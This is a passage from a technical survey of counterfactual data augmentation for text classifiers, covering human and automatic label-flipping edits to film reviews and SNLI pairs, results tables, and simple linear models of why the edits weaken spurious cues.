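Many edits replaced an adjective, but others would be hard to make from a word list. One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to make the praise sarcastic, and a third changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. There is usually more than one small set of words that could reverse a review, and two workers with the same review often edited different places. Of the positions that either worker changed, both changed 25.5% on average, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews.

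The table gives original accuracy followed by edited accuracy, in per cent. The Bi-LSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

| Training reviews | Support vector machine | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (about 3,400) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
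| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 revised | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

The Bi-LSTM trained on the original reviews lost almost 24 points of accuracy on the edited ones. Training on both versions brought it to 92.0% on the edited reviews and slightly raised its accuracy on the originals, to 81.5% (81.7% in the paper's text). BERT trained on the originals lost only about 5 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on a much larger body of text helped, since the irrelevant cues in film reviews may not hold in that text.

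The revised reviews helped beyond making the training set larger. Doubling the number of original reviews instead raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy on edited reviews by only 4 points, and training on 19,000 originals brought it to only 68.0%. Compared with training on the same number of originals, training on a mix of original and revised reviews lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points for the support vector machine and 1.7 for BERT, but raised it by 1.1 for the Bi-LSTM.

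Words such as "horror", "script" and "romantic" show why it worked. Linear classifiers trained on either version alone gave these words large weights. Workers had no reason to change them, so in the combined data they appeared about equally often with each label, and their weights shrank.

Edited accuracy may still overstate the benefit, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions. A support vector machine trained only on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews, while one trained on as many originals scored 80.0% on other originals. This suggests that revised reviews are easier to classify for a model trained on others like them. Workers who made reviews positive most often inserted "great", "good" and "best". BERT could also tell originals from revisions 77.3% of the time. Some of the rise in edited accuracy may therefore come from learning the workers'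 habits, which is one reason to also test on texts from other sources, as described in the next section.

The second dataset was for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The sentence pairs came from SNLI, a collection based on photo captions. BERT was fragile on this task, scoring 72.2% on original pairs but 39.7% on pairs with an edited premise when trained on 1,670 original pairs. Adding edited pairs, for a total of 8,300, changed these scores to 73.5% and 64.6%. Training on 8,300 original pairs instead gave 77.8% and 44.6%, so at equal size, including the edits lowered accuracy on original pairs by about 4 points and raised it on edited premises by 20.

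### Replacing the workers with a program

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses a program to make the edits. The program works with logistic regression, a classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Positive weights push a text toward the label "positive", and negative weights push it toward "negative".

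1. Train the classifier on the original texts and list the words with the largest weights in either direction, about 200 per dataset.
2. Take a text that contains one of these words, such as "boring", and remove the word.
3. Search the texts with the opposite label for one that contains a different listed word but not "boring". Remove that word too, and compare what remains of the two texts using BERT's internal representations.
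4. Do this for every text that contains "boring" and keep the most similar pair, called the closest opposite match.
5. Treat "boring" as task-relevant if the similarity of that pair is above 0.95.
6. Look up its antonyms, and accept only those whose weight in the original classifier has the opposite sign. If there are none, try the antonyms of its synonyms.
7. In every training text with at least one task-relevant word, replace all such words with antonyms and reverse the label.
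8. Train a new classifier on the original and edited texts together.

The matching step finds natural experiments, which are pairs of similar texts with opposite labels. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" differ only in the adjective and its article, so the adjective probably decides the label. The similarity score is only a rough guide, though. This pair scores 0.977, while "It was a boring read" and "The book was great and long" score 0.998, even though they differ in more words.

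Human annotators agreed that 27 of the 32 words above the threshold were task-relevant for the IMDB data, and 19 of 23 for the Kindle book reviews. But the method missed far more task-relevant words than it found. For the full-length IMDB reviews, annotators marked 65 task-relevant words among the strongly weighted ones and 282 in the whole vocabulary.

Wang and Culotta illustrate the effect with the Kindle review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". The word "free" occurred mostly in negative reviews, and the original classifier gave it a weight of −1.41. In logistic regression,

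p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum of weights))

so a review that was otherwise evenly balanced would have a 20% chance of being positive if it contained "free". The program adds a copy with "interesting" in place of "boring" and the label "positive". After training on such copies, the weight of "free" was −0.919, which corresponds to a 29% chance.

The weight of "free" fell by only a third, probably because most reviews containing the word had no edited copy. Suppose "free" appeared in 100 negative and 25 positive reviews, a ratio of 4 to 1. If every review had an edited copy with the opposite label, the totals would be 125 and 125. If only one in six contained a word that the program could swap, they would be about 104 and 42, still a ratio of 2.5 to 1. These counts are invented, and a real weight also depends on the other words in each review, but the example shows how much the reduction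 depends on the word list's coverage.

Relevant words also gained weight. "Awesome" went from 0.584 to 1.838, and "terrible" from −1.283 to −2.336. The original classifier had misclassified "Really good movie" as negative because the negative weight of "movie" (−0.236) cancelled the small positive weight of "good" (0.231). In the new classifier, "good" had a weight of 0.714 and "movie" 0.028, and the phrase was correctly classified as positive.

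Wang and Culotta tested the method on the reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had edited, both as full reviews and split into sentences. They also tested it on 500 Kindle sentences that they had edited themselves. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy on the original and edited texts.

| Edits added to the training data | Long IMDB reviews | IMDB sentences | Kindle sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
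| None | 81.6 / 61.5 | 71.1 / 60.5 | 88.8 / 51.4 |
| Swaps, automatically found words | 74.2 / 74.4 | 68.5 / 66.0 | 86.6 / 62.4 |
| Swaps, human list from strongly weighted words | 76.0 / 81.8 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 88.2 / 66.2 |
| Swaps, human list from whole vocabulary | 77.3 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 72.0 |
| Human edits | 81.8 / 86.9 | 70.5 / 76.2 | not available |

With a full human word list, swaps came within about a point of the accuracy that human edits gave on the edited long reviews. The list can be shorter, because accuracy on edited reviews levelled off at around 100 words. Words further down the list are rare and tend to occur alongside others that already trigger an edit. Marking 100 words is much less work than rewriting 1,707 reviews. Penalising large weights more heavily, a standard remedy, did almost nothing. Over a wide range of settings, accuracy on the edited long reviews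 never rose above 61.7%.

### Why accuracy on the originals fell

Automatic swaps lowered accuracy on the original long reviews by 7.4 points, and even using the full human list lowered it by 4.3. Wang and Culotta attribute the drop to the classifier discarding useful cues. A word like "free" predicts the label in test reviews from the same source, so a classifier that relies on it less will make more mistakes there.

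The results with human edits count against this explanation. These edits also weaken irrelevant cues, and training on them gave the highest accuracy on edited reviews, yet accuracy on the original reviews was 81.8% with them and 81.6% without. With 488 test reviews, a true drop of two or three points could go undetected, but a drop of seven is unlikely to.

Faulty edits would explain the results better. A long review usually expresses its sentiment many times. If the program swaps "terrible" but leaves "a waste of two hours", the edited review is still mostly negative but is now labelled "positive". *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives real examples from Wang and Culotta's method. One review complains that a film was so watered down that it was "amazing they had the guts to call it Wuthering Heights". The program changed "amazing" to "unimpressive" and labelled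 the review positive. Another reviewer wrote "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast" and then praised the game. The program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" and labelled the review negative, although it was as positive as before.

Comparing word lists of different lengths distinguishes the two explanations. A longer list lets the program edit more reviews, which should weaken more cues and lower original accuracy further. It also makes each edit more complete, which should reduce wrong labels and so raise accuracy. On the long reviews, replacing the automatic list with the full human list raised original accuracy from 74.2% to 77.3%.

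Further evidence comes from the appendix, where Wang and Culotta cut the combined training data back to the size of the original set, so edits replaced some of the originals. They say accuracy changed by less than 0.04 (4 percentage points), but original accuracy on the long reviews fell from 74.2% to 64.8% with automatically found words. With human edits, it fell only from 81.8% to 80.7%. If the loss came mainly from discarded cues, human edits should have lowered accuracy much more than they did.

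The Kindle results are harder to interpret. Switching from the shorter human list to the full one cut accuracy on the original reviews from 88.2% to 75.2%. The unaugmented classifier also had its largest gap between original and edited accuracy on this data, which suggests that it relied heavily on cues and so had more accuracy to lose. An LSTM trained with the same full list lost much less. Its original accuracy fell from 90.8% to 86.4%, while its edited accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.0%. There are no human-edited Kindle reviews to train on, so it is unclear how much of either loss was due to bad edits. For the long reviews, though, bad edits probably account for most of the loss.

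### From antonym swaps to language models

Later methods tried to produce better edits. *Reinforced Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Dual Sentiment Classification* (Chen, Xia and Yu, 2021) still took its replacements from WordNet but generated 32 versions of each sentence. Its generator might turn "a good and funny story" into "a stale and boring narration". The generator learned by trial and error to favour versions that lowered one classifier's confidence in the old label and raised a second classifier's confidence in the new one.

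They also kept the edited sentences separate from the original training data and trained one classifier on each. At test time, the program reversed the test sentence too, and used the second classifier when the first had low confidence. On SST, this raised an LSTM's accuracy on the original test sentences from 80.3% to 83.0%. Their own version of Wang and Culotta's method, which merges the two kinds of data, lowered it to 76.0%. The differences were smaller with BERT, which scored 91.5% without augmentation, 92.0% with their method and 89.5% with merging. They did not measure accuracy on edited test sentences.

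Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, used a trained classifier instead of a word list to choose which words to replace. They masked the words with the largest gradients and had T5, a Google language model that can fill gaps in text, write replacements to fit the opposite label. At first, T5 often restored the original words regardless of the label. Adding a penalty for this raised the share of successful flips on SNLI from 42% to 69%. They then discarded every edit that a classifier trained on the original texts did not assign to the new label.

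With BERT as the final classifier, training on AutoCAD's edits raised sentiment accuracy on edited texts from 87.5% to 91.8%, while accuracy on original texts barely changed (88.4% to 88.2%). For inference, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 71.4% on edited texts and from 84.8% to 87.3% on original texts, slightly better than the 70.9% and 85.8% achieved with human edits. However, if the classifier used to filter edits relies on an irrelevant cue, it will reject good edits in which that cue points to the old label, and those edits would do the most to correct it.

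*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) aimed to produce varied edits. A search program looked through about 8 million review sentences for ones similar to the original review but opposite in sentiment. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, then edited the original review using words from those sentences. The prompt reused the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers and added four examples.

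| Added to the full IMDB training set | Original accuracy | Edited accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.0 | 83.8 |
| More ordinary reviews | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-3 edits without the search | 91.1 | 86.2 |
| CORE edits | 91.2 | 86.4 |
| Human edits | 91.3 | 88.5 |

Dixit and colleagues checked 100 of CORE's IMDB edits by hand and found that 41% had the wrong label, yet accuracy on the original texts did not fall. This seems to be only weak evidence against blaming bad edits for the losses in Wang and Culotta's experiments, because the proportions of edits were very different. CORE's 1,700 edits made up 7% of the training data, so wrongly labelled edits were less than 3% of the total. In Wang and Culotta's long-review experiment, there could be almost as many edits as originals.

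Howard and colleagues changed more of the original text. They kept content words such as "film" and "plot devices" and used a version of GPT-2 trained only on text of the opposite sentiment to write a new sentence around them. Training on these rewrites gave higher accuracy than Wang and Culotta's swaps on almost every test set, including edited reviews, though training on human edits still worked better for test reviews that people had edited. *CoBA* (2025), a later method aimed partly at gender bias, also drops the requirement for a minimal label-flipping edit.

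### Edits by recent language models

Recent models write more fluent edits from a simple prompt, but fluency alone has not been enough. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined minimal label-flipping edits from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a second kind of augmented example. They deleted one part of speech at a time, such as all the verbs, to find which ones hardly affected a classifier's accuracy. They then created the second kind of example by hiding random words from those parts of speech and keeping the label.

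Their training method adds a second loss to cross-entropy:

max(0, d(original, masked copy) − d(original, edit) + margin)

Here d is the distance between the classifier's internal representations of two texts. The loss is zero only when the original is closer to its masked copy than to its label-flipping edit by at least the margin. Like Zaidan and colleagues' rule for contrast documents, the loss uses the pairing between texts, which ordinary training on a merged dataset does not use.

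They tested a large version of RoBERTa on the reviews and an inference dataset from Kaushik and colleagues' study, and on social-media statements that crowd workers had rewritten to remove sexism. The cells again show accuracy on the original and edited texts.

| Training data | Film reviews | Sexism | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 94.1 / 92.3 | 92.7 / 49.2 | 87.5 / 69.9 |
| With human edits | 93.2 / 95.5 | 91.8 / 91.8 | 88.3 / 71.6 |
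| With CORE edits | 91.7 / 95.2 | not tested | 64.7 / 57.3 |
| SALAD | 93.8 / 95.9 | 93.1 / 88.5 | 88.4 / 80.9 |

People wrote all the edited test texts, so SALAD's scores do not depend on the model having seen the test editor's habits in training. The scores are therefore stronger evidence than scores on edits by the language model that produced the training edits. RoBERTa without augmentation lost less than 2 points on edited film reviews, which leaves little room for improvement on the task that most of these studies use. The sexism classifier did no better than chance on edited statements until it was trained on edits.

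On film reviews, the language model's edits alone did not improve accuracy. GPT edits with ordinary training gave an average of 92.4% across the original and edited tests, below the 93.2% of RoBERTa without augmentation. Human edits gave 94.3%, and the complete method gave 94.8%. Replacing SALAD's masked copies with random word changes gave 95.0%, so the paired loss probably mattered more on these tests than the choice of words to mask.

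The CORE row supports the point about proportions. CORE's film-review edits had left accuracy on the original texts unchanged when they made up 7% of the training data. Here, Bae and colleagues added edits from the same collection to only 1,707 originals, and that accuracy fell by 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 point when they added human edits. The classifiers also differed, so the two CORE results are not strictly comparable. CORE's sharp drop on inference probably has another cause, since Dixit and colleagues wrote those edits for a different dataset and left out the "neutral" label.

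*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of good and bad edits. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a classifier predicts the sentiment toward one feature of a product, so an edit must reverse the opinion of the screen, for example, without changing the opinion of the battery. Swapping words from a list does this badly. Replacing "nice" with "poor" in "The trackpad is nice and smooth" gives "The trackpad is poor and smooth", which is neither positive nor negative.

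The method, CAVE-ABSA, finds the words about the chosen feature, has a language model rewrite them, and repairs the grammar. It then keeps an edit only if it passes six checks. For example, opinions of other features must stay the same, and nothing in the sentence may contradict the new opinion. The table compares CAVE-ABSA with simpler methods. In the table, "contradictory edits" are those that an outside evaluator still found after filtering.

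| Edits added to the training data | Contradictory edits | Original accuracy | Score on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| Word-list swaps | 46.7% | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| Changes to a graph of the sentence's meaning | 32.8% | 86.9 | 65.3 |
| Language model, prompt only | 14.6% | 87.6 | 68.7 |
| CAVE-ABSA | 4.6% | 88.4 | 74.6 |

Both scores rise as the share of contradictory edits falls, and the two cleanest sets of edits improved original accuracy instead of lowering it. This is consistent with faulty edits causing the losses, but the methods also differ in fluency and in how much of the sentence they change, so contradictions may not be the only reason. Rafiuddin and colleagues also used CAVE-ABSA to build their robustness tests, which probably favours the classifier trained on its edits.

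When a model checks whether edits flip the label, the measured success rate depends on which model is used. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) shows this by comparing judges ranging from the editing model itself to an independent model. Adding the edits to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on the original test sets by up to 15.13% on average, which also suggests that augmentation need not reduce accuracy on the original data. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises its edits in response to feedback, so a failed first attempt need not be discarded.

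Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, targeted particular cues in SNLI. A small classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not do the task properly, still got 61.6% right. To find the phrases responsible, he scored every two-word phrase for each label:

score = log(number of times the phrase occurs with the label) × log(P(label given phrase) / P(label))

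"Nobody is" occurred 1,784 times, always with the label "contradiction", so it scores about 7.5 × 1.1, or 8.2. "In the" occurred 33,127 times, but only 42% of those uses, about 13,900, were with "contradiction", so it scores about 9.5 × 0.23, or 2.2. An older measure, which multiplies by the count itself instead of its logarithm, ranked "in the" first.

OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then edited the premises of pairs that contained the top phrases and left the hypotheses unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" follows from a premise about boys on a trampoline but contradicts the edited premise, which places them "inside". Both gpt-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to approve each edit. In the finished set, every targeted phrase appeared equally often with conflicting labels.

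Half of the special test set is original pairs, and the other half is edited versions of those pairs. The strictest measure counts a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both versions right, which a classifier that reads only the hypothesis cannot do.

| Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy on the special test set | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
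| Then originals with targeted phrases and their edits | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| The same, with as many random SNLI pairs mixed in | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Training further on the targeted pairs alone lowered original accuracy by 5.3 points. Mixing in a fresh random sample of SNLI on each pass through the data reduced the drop to 1.0 point, with no loss on the strict measure. This suggests that the model didn't have to lose most of that accuracy to ignore the cues.

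Román Jaimes attributes the larger loss to forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills when it trains on something new. Label imbalance may also have contributed. He never edited a premise to make a pair "neutral", so only about a sixth of the targeted pairs had that label, compared with a third of SNLI. A classifier trained on the targeted pairs alone would learn to choose "neutral" too rarely, and the random SNLI pairs would partly correct this.

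## Mathematical models of label-flipping edits, and tests of their predictions

When a worker rewrites "My Kindle copy was boring" to flip its label, they leave "Kindle" alone, but a classifier trained on the result relies less on that word. Two small mathematical models explain why, and one also explains why such edits can make a classifier worse on texts from other sources. Both models represent a text as two or three numbers, so the effect of training can be calculated exactly.

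### One relevant feature and one cue

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, described each text by a relevant feature x₁ and an irrelevant cue x₂. For a book review, x₁ could be how dull the reviewer found the book and x₂ how much the review talks about a Kindle. Both depend on a hidden quantity z, such as how cheaply the publisher produced the book, and the label y (here, how negative the review is) depends only on x₁:

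x₁ = b·z + noise

x₂ = c·z + noise

y = a·x₁ + noise

Linear regression predicts y from a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, using the weights that minimize squared error. With enough data, x₁ gets the weight a and x₂ gets the weight 0, because the cue x₂ is correlated with the label y but does not improve a prediction that already uses x₁.

The result changes if the regression sees only a noisy version of x₁. The cue x₂ then helps to estimate the true x₁, because both depend on z. If a, b, c and all the variances are 1, the weights of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 with perfect measurement. They become 0.6 and 0.2 when the measurement noise also has variance 1, and approach 0 and 0.5 as that noise grows. If x₁ and x₂ both have measurement noise of variance 1, x₁ regains some weight and x₂ loses some, giving about 0.63 and 0.13.

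Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network that learns an imperfect representation of texts from limited data has a problem similar to observing words with noise, though they acknowledge that words are not literally observed this way.

A label-flipping edit breaks the connection between x₁ and z. Each review now appears twice with the same x₂, once for each label, with an x₁ that fits that label. The cue x₂ is therefore uncorrelated with both the label and x₁, so its weight is 0 however noisy x₁ is.

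They also considered the reverse direction, in which the reviewer's opinion determines the wording. The cue then gets some weight even without measurement noise, because wording is an imperfect guide to opinion. In this version, the editor writes the review the same person would have written with the opposite opinion, and the edits again bring the cue's weight to 0.

### Replacing passages with random words

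Adding noise to the training texts is one way to test the model. Noise in the relevant words should make a classifier rely more on cues, and so reduce its accuracy more on texts from another source than on texts from the same source. Noise in the remaining words should do less harm to accuracy on the other source, and might even improve it.

Kaushik and colleagues replaced either marked or unmarked words in film reviews with random ones, trained classifiers on the result, and tested them on film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses. In one set of training reviews, the marked words were those that crowd workers had changed to flip the label. In the other, they were the passages that Zaidan and colleagues' annotator had marked. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the marked words or all the unmarked ones. Longformer is a language model for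 long texts.

| Classifier and source of marks | Marked words: film reviews | Marked words: Yelp | Other words: film reviews | Other words: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, crowd workers | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, crowd workers | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Support vector machine, annotator | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Longformer, annotator | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |

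The first support vector machine initially classified 87.8% of film reviews and 79.9% of Yelp reviews correctly. Without the marked words, its accuracy fell to about 77% on film reviews and to 51% on Yelp, where it did no better than guessing. The words the workers had left alone therefore carried a good deal of information about the sentiment of film reviews, but almost none that was useful on Yelp.

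In every row, replacing the marked words lowered accuracy more on Yelp, and replacing the others lowered it more on film reviews, as the model predicts. But accuracy on Yelp rose in only two of the four rows, and BERT's fell by 13.6 points. Some of the unmarked words were probably relevant, and random words may also disrupt the context that BERT uses to interpret the other words.

The results for natural language inference are less clear. Replacing the marked words lowered BERT's score by about 20 points on sentence pairs from the same source and by 21.3 to 31.5 points on other test sets. Replacing the unmarked words lowered it by 6.2 points on pairs from the same source and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the other sets. But Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, so in many pairs the marked words outnumbered the rest. That alone could explain why replacing the marked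 words lowered scores more overall.

They also tried the test on words chosen by attention or gradients instead of by people, and the pattern did not appear. They propose using the test to check whether an attribution method has found the relevant words. It doesn't measure faithfulness, however, since a faithful method would fail it whenever the classifier relied on an irrelevant word such as "Kindle".

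### Human edits and automatic rewriting

If the benefit of the edits comes from breaking the link between cue and label, a program's edits might work as well as a person's. Kaushik and colleagues tried four style-transfer programs, published between 2017 and 2020, which try to change a sentence's tone while keeping its content. The training sets in the table are all about the same size. Each cell shows the accuracy of a support vector machine, then of BERT.

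| Training data | Amazon reviews | Tweets | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews only | 74.5 / 80.0 | 63.1 / 72.6 | 81.9 / 84.3 |
| Originals and automatic rewrites, best program in each case | 74.3 / 78.4 | 62.8 / 79.3 | 81.3 / 84.7 |
| Originals and human edits | 79.3 / 83.3 | 66.8 / 82.8 | 85.6 / 86.6 |

Human edits raised accuracy by 2.3 to 10.2 points compared with the same number of original texts. None of these test texts came from the workers who wrote the training edits.

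The paper reports that automatic rewrites often did better than originals alone, but its full results show this in only 8 of 48 comparisons, six of them on tweets. The rewriting programs worked sentence by sentence and cut off anything beyond 30 tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the language models researchers now use to write edits.

### When an edit changes only some of the relevant features

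Most texts have more than one relevant feature. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. A worker can turn this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, "two" appears equally often with both labels, just as an irrelevant word would, and the classifier learns to ignore numbers.

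In their model the label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label times a fixed mean, plus noise with variance 1. A larger mean makes the feature more informative. Without edits, linear regression on unlimited data gives each feature the weight

mean / (1 + sum of the squared means of all features)

An edit moves a feature to the values typical of the opposite class and reverses the label. When every original has an edited copy, any feature the edits do not change becomes uncorrelated with the label and gets weight 0, even if it is relevant. The formula still holds for the edited features, with the sum taken over only those features.

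Suppose there are two relevant features with means 0.6 and 0.8, and a cue with mean 1. Editing both relevant features gives the ideal weights of 0.3 and 0.4 for those features and 0 for the cue. The table also shows the resulting accuracy when the cue is related to the label as it was in training, when it is unrelated to the label, and when it points to the wrong label as often as it pointed to the right one in training. Joshi and He's paper does not include these accuracies, which follow from its set-up, or the rows for a 10% share and for mixed edits.

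| Edits in the training data | Weights (first, second, cue) | Cue as in training | Cue unrelated | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.267, 0.333 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| First feature only | 0.441, 0, 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Second feature only | 0, 0.488, 0 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Both features in every edit | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| First feature only, edits are 10% of the data | 0.297, 0.199, 0.249 | 91% | 78% | 58% |
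| First feature in half of the edits, second in the other half | 0.240, 0.266, −0.089 | 77% | 83% | 89% |

Editing only the first feature removes both the cue and the more informative of the two relevant features. Whether this helps depends on the test set. Accuracy falls from 76% to 73% if the cue has merely stopped being useful, but rises substantially if the cue has reversed.

Even perfect edits reduce performance by 8 points when the cue predicts the label as well as it did in training. The loss is unusually large in this example because the cue is as informative as the two relevant features together.

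Joshi and He measure error differently, as the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output when the cue is unrelated to the label. That error is 0.17 without edits and 0.24 when only the first feature is edited. They assume that the squared means of the relevant features add up to 1 and that the cue's mean is 1, as in the example. If m is the squared mean of the edited feature, the error is

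(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

This exceeds the error without edits (1/6) when m is below 0.5. The paper gives a threshold of 0.767 instead. The proof in its appendix omits the correlation between the edited and unedited relevant features, which exists because both depend on the label. The second feature in the example has m = 0.64, which lies between the two thresholds. According to the paper's threshold, editing this feature alone would increase the error, but the error falls to 0.11.

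A different calculation supports the lower threshold. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between a classifier's weights and the ideal ones. With Joshi and He's values, their formula also gives 0.5. They call the problem "myopia" and note that whether edits help or hurt depends on how much of the relevant information they cover.

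The last two rows of the table suggest two ways to avoid this problem. When edits make up only a tenth of the data, the original examples keep some weight on the unedited relevant feature, and accuracy with an unrelated cue rises slightly to 78%. When different edits change different features, accuracy reaches 83%, nearly the ideal, although no single edit is complete. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses a similar scheme, in which each edit reverses one randomly chosen relevant attribute, using a model that also allows pairs of features to interact.

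An edit can also change the wrong words. In the linear model, editing only the cue and reversing the label gives weights of 0, 0 and 0.5, so the classifier relies only on the cue. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) discusses this mistake for beer reviews labelled by smell, where a program may rewrite "It tastes fantastic" by accident. The mistake does less harm if the new sentence about taste does not match the new label, because taste then does not predict smell in the edited reviews.

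### Tests by type of edit

To test whether real classifiers behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the human edits to SNLI by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on edits of every type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The figures are percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantifiers | Negation | Words deleted |
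|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by more than 4 points but lowered it on negation edits by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements worked better on edit types not seen in training, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with several others.

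Some of these losses depend on the particular sample, and the negation test has only 80 examples. In an appendix's averages over several samples of the training data, classifiers trained on replaced words or phrases did at least as well as the baseline on every type of edit. Those trained on insertions still did much worse than the baseline on negation, with 57.8% against 66.8%.

The loss also disappeared with a larger training set. With 7,000 pairs, of which 10% were edits, the classifier trained on insertions scored 77.3% on negation, the same as the baseline. Joshi and He explain that the many unedited examples stop the classifier from fitting too closely to one type of edit. The linear model leads to the same conclusion, because the unedited pairs preserve the correlation between the label and the features that the edits leave alone. Joshi and He found something similar with BoolQ, a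 set of yes/no questions about short passages. Only 683 of the 9,427 examples in each training set were edits, and edits that replaced words raised accuracy on all five types tested.

With the training set kept at 1,400 examples, using all six types of edit instead of insertions alone also raised accuracy on MNLI. This inference dataset draws on ten sources of text, while SNLI uses photo captions. The gain matches the linear model's result for mixed edits.

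### Edits compared with more ordinary data

Even varied edits may not help a model more than collecting additional unedited examples. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 SNLI pairs that included human edits, on 8,300 unedited pairs, and on only the 1,700 original pairs from which the edits were made. The model trained with edits did better on MNLI than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs.

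They suggest that edits add less new language than unedited examples do. The edited set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set and 21,500 in the 1,700 originals. They assume that an edit takes a worker about as long as writing a new example. If so, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data.

Joshi and He found that edits gave higher accuracy on MNLI than the same number of unedited pairs below about 2,000 examples, but lower accuracy above that. With the whole edited set, BERT scored slightly higher on MNLI than with unedited data (60.2% against 59.7%), while RoBERTa scored lower (70.0% against 73.8%). For BoolQ, adding more edits worsened results on another reading-comprehension dataset.

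Sentiment classifiers did benefit from human edits in tests on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp when the training sets were the same size. Fan and colleagues plausibly explain this by arguing that sentiment depends on relatively few features, so one edit tends to change most of them, while inference can depend on a verb, a number, a place or a negation. Film reviews are also long enough for workers to change several sentences at once.

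Human edits can also strengthen an irrelevant cue. In SNLI, most hypotheses with words such as "no" and "not" were already contradictions, and the edited data raised that share further. Huang and colleagues used a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The classifier trained with edits did worse than the one trained on the same number of unedited pairs, and worse than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals, so the edits themselves hurt its performance.

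In Joshi and He's version of this test, edits lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6%. They also tested naturally written MNLI pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, where accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

The edits similarly strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment in the training data. SNLI pairs are more likely to be entailments, meaning that the hypothesis follows from the premise, when at least nine in ten words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. It is unclear whether the edits made classifiers rely more on this link, because classifiers trained with and without edits both scored below 10% on the examples designed to expose this reliance.

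### Linear models and deep networks

In both linear models, any feature that the edits leave unchanged loses its correlation with the label, and therefore its weight. Kaushik and colleagues' model has only one relevant feature, so the edits leave only the spurious cue unchanged. Joshi and He's model has several, so useful features that an edit leaves unchanged can lose their weight too. The gains on sentiment and the disappointing results on inference are thus compatible.

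Neither model explains how a deep network would find the features. In the equations, the number of children is already separate from the verb, but a network has to work out such features from words. Pre-training, which has no counterpart in the linear models, may have taught it many of them. Joshi and He suggest that this is why edits did not help RoBERTa, which had seen more text than BERT and could already learn from rarer features in the unedited pairs.

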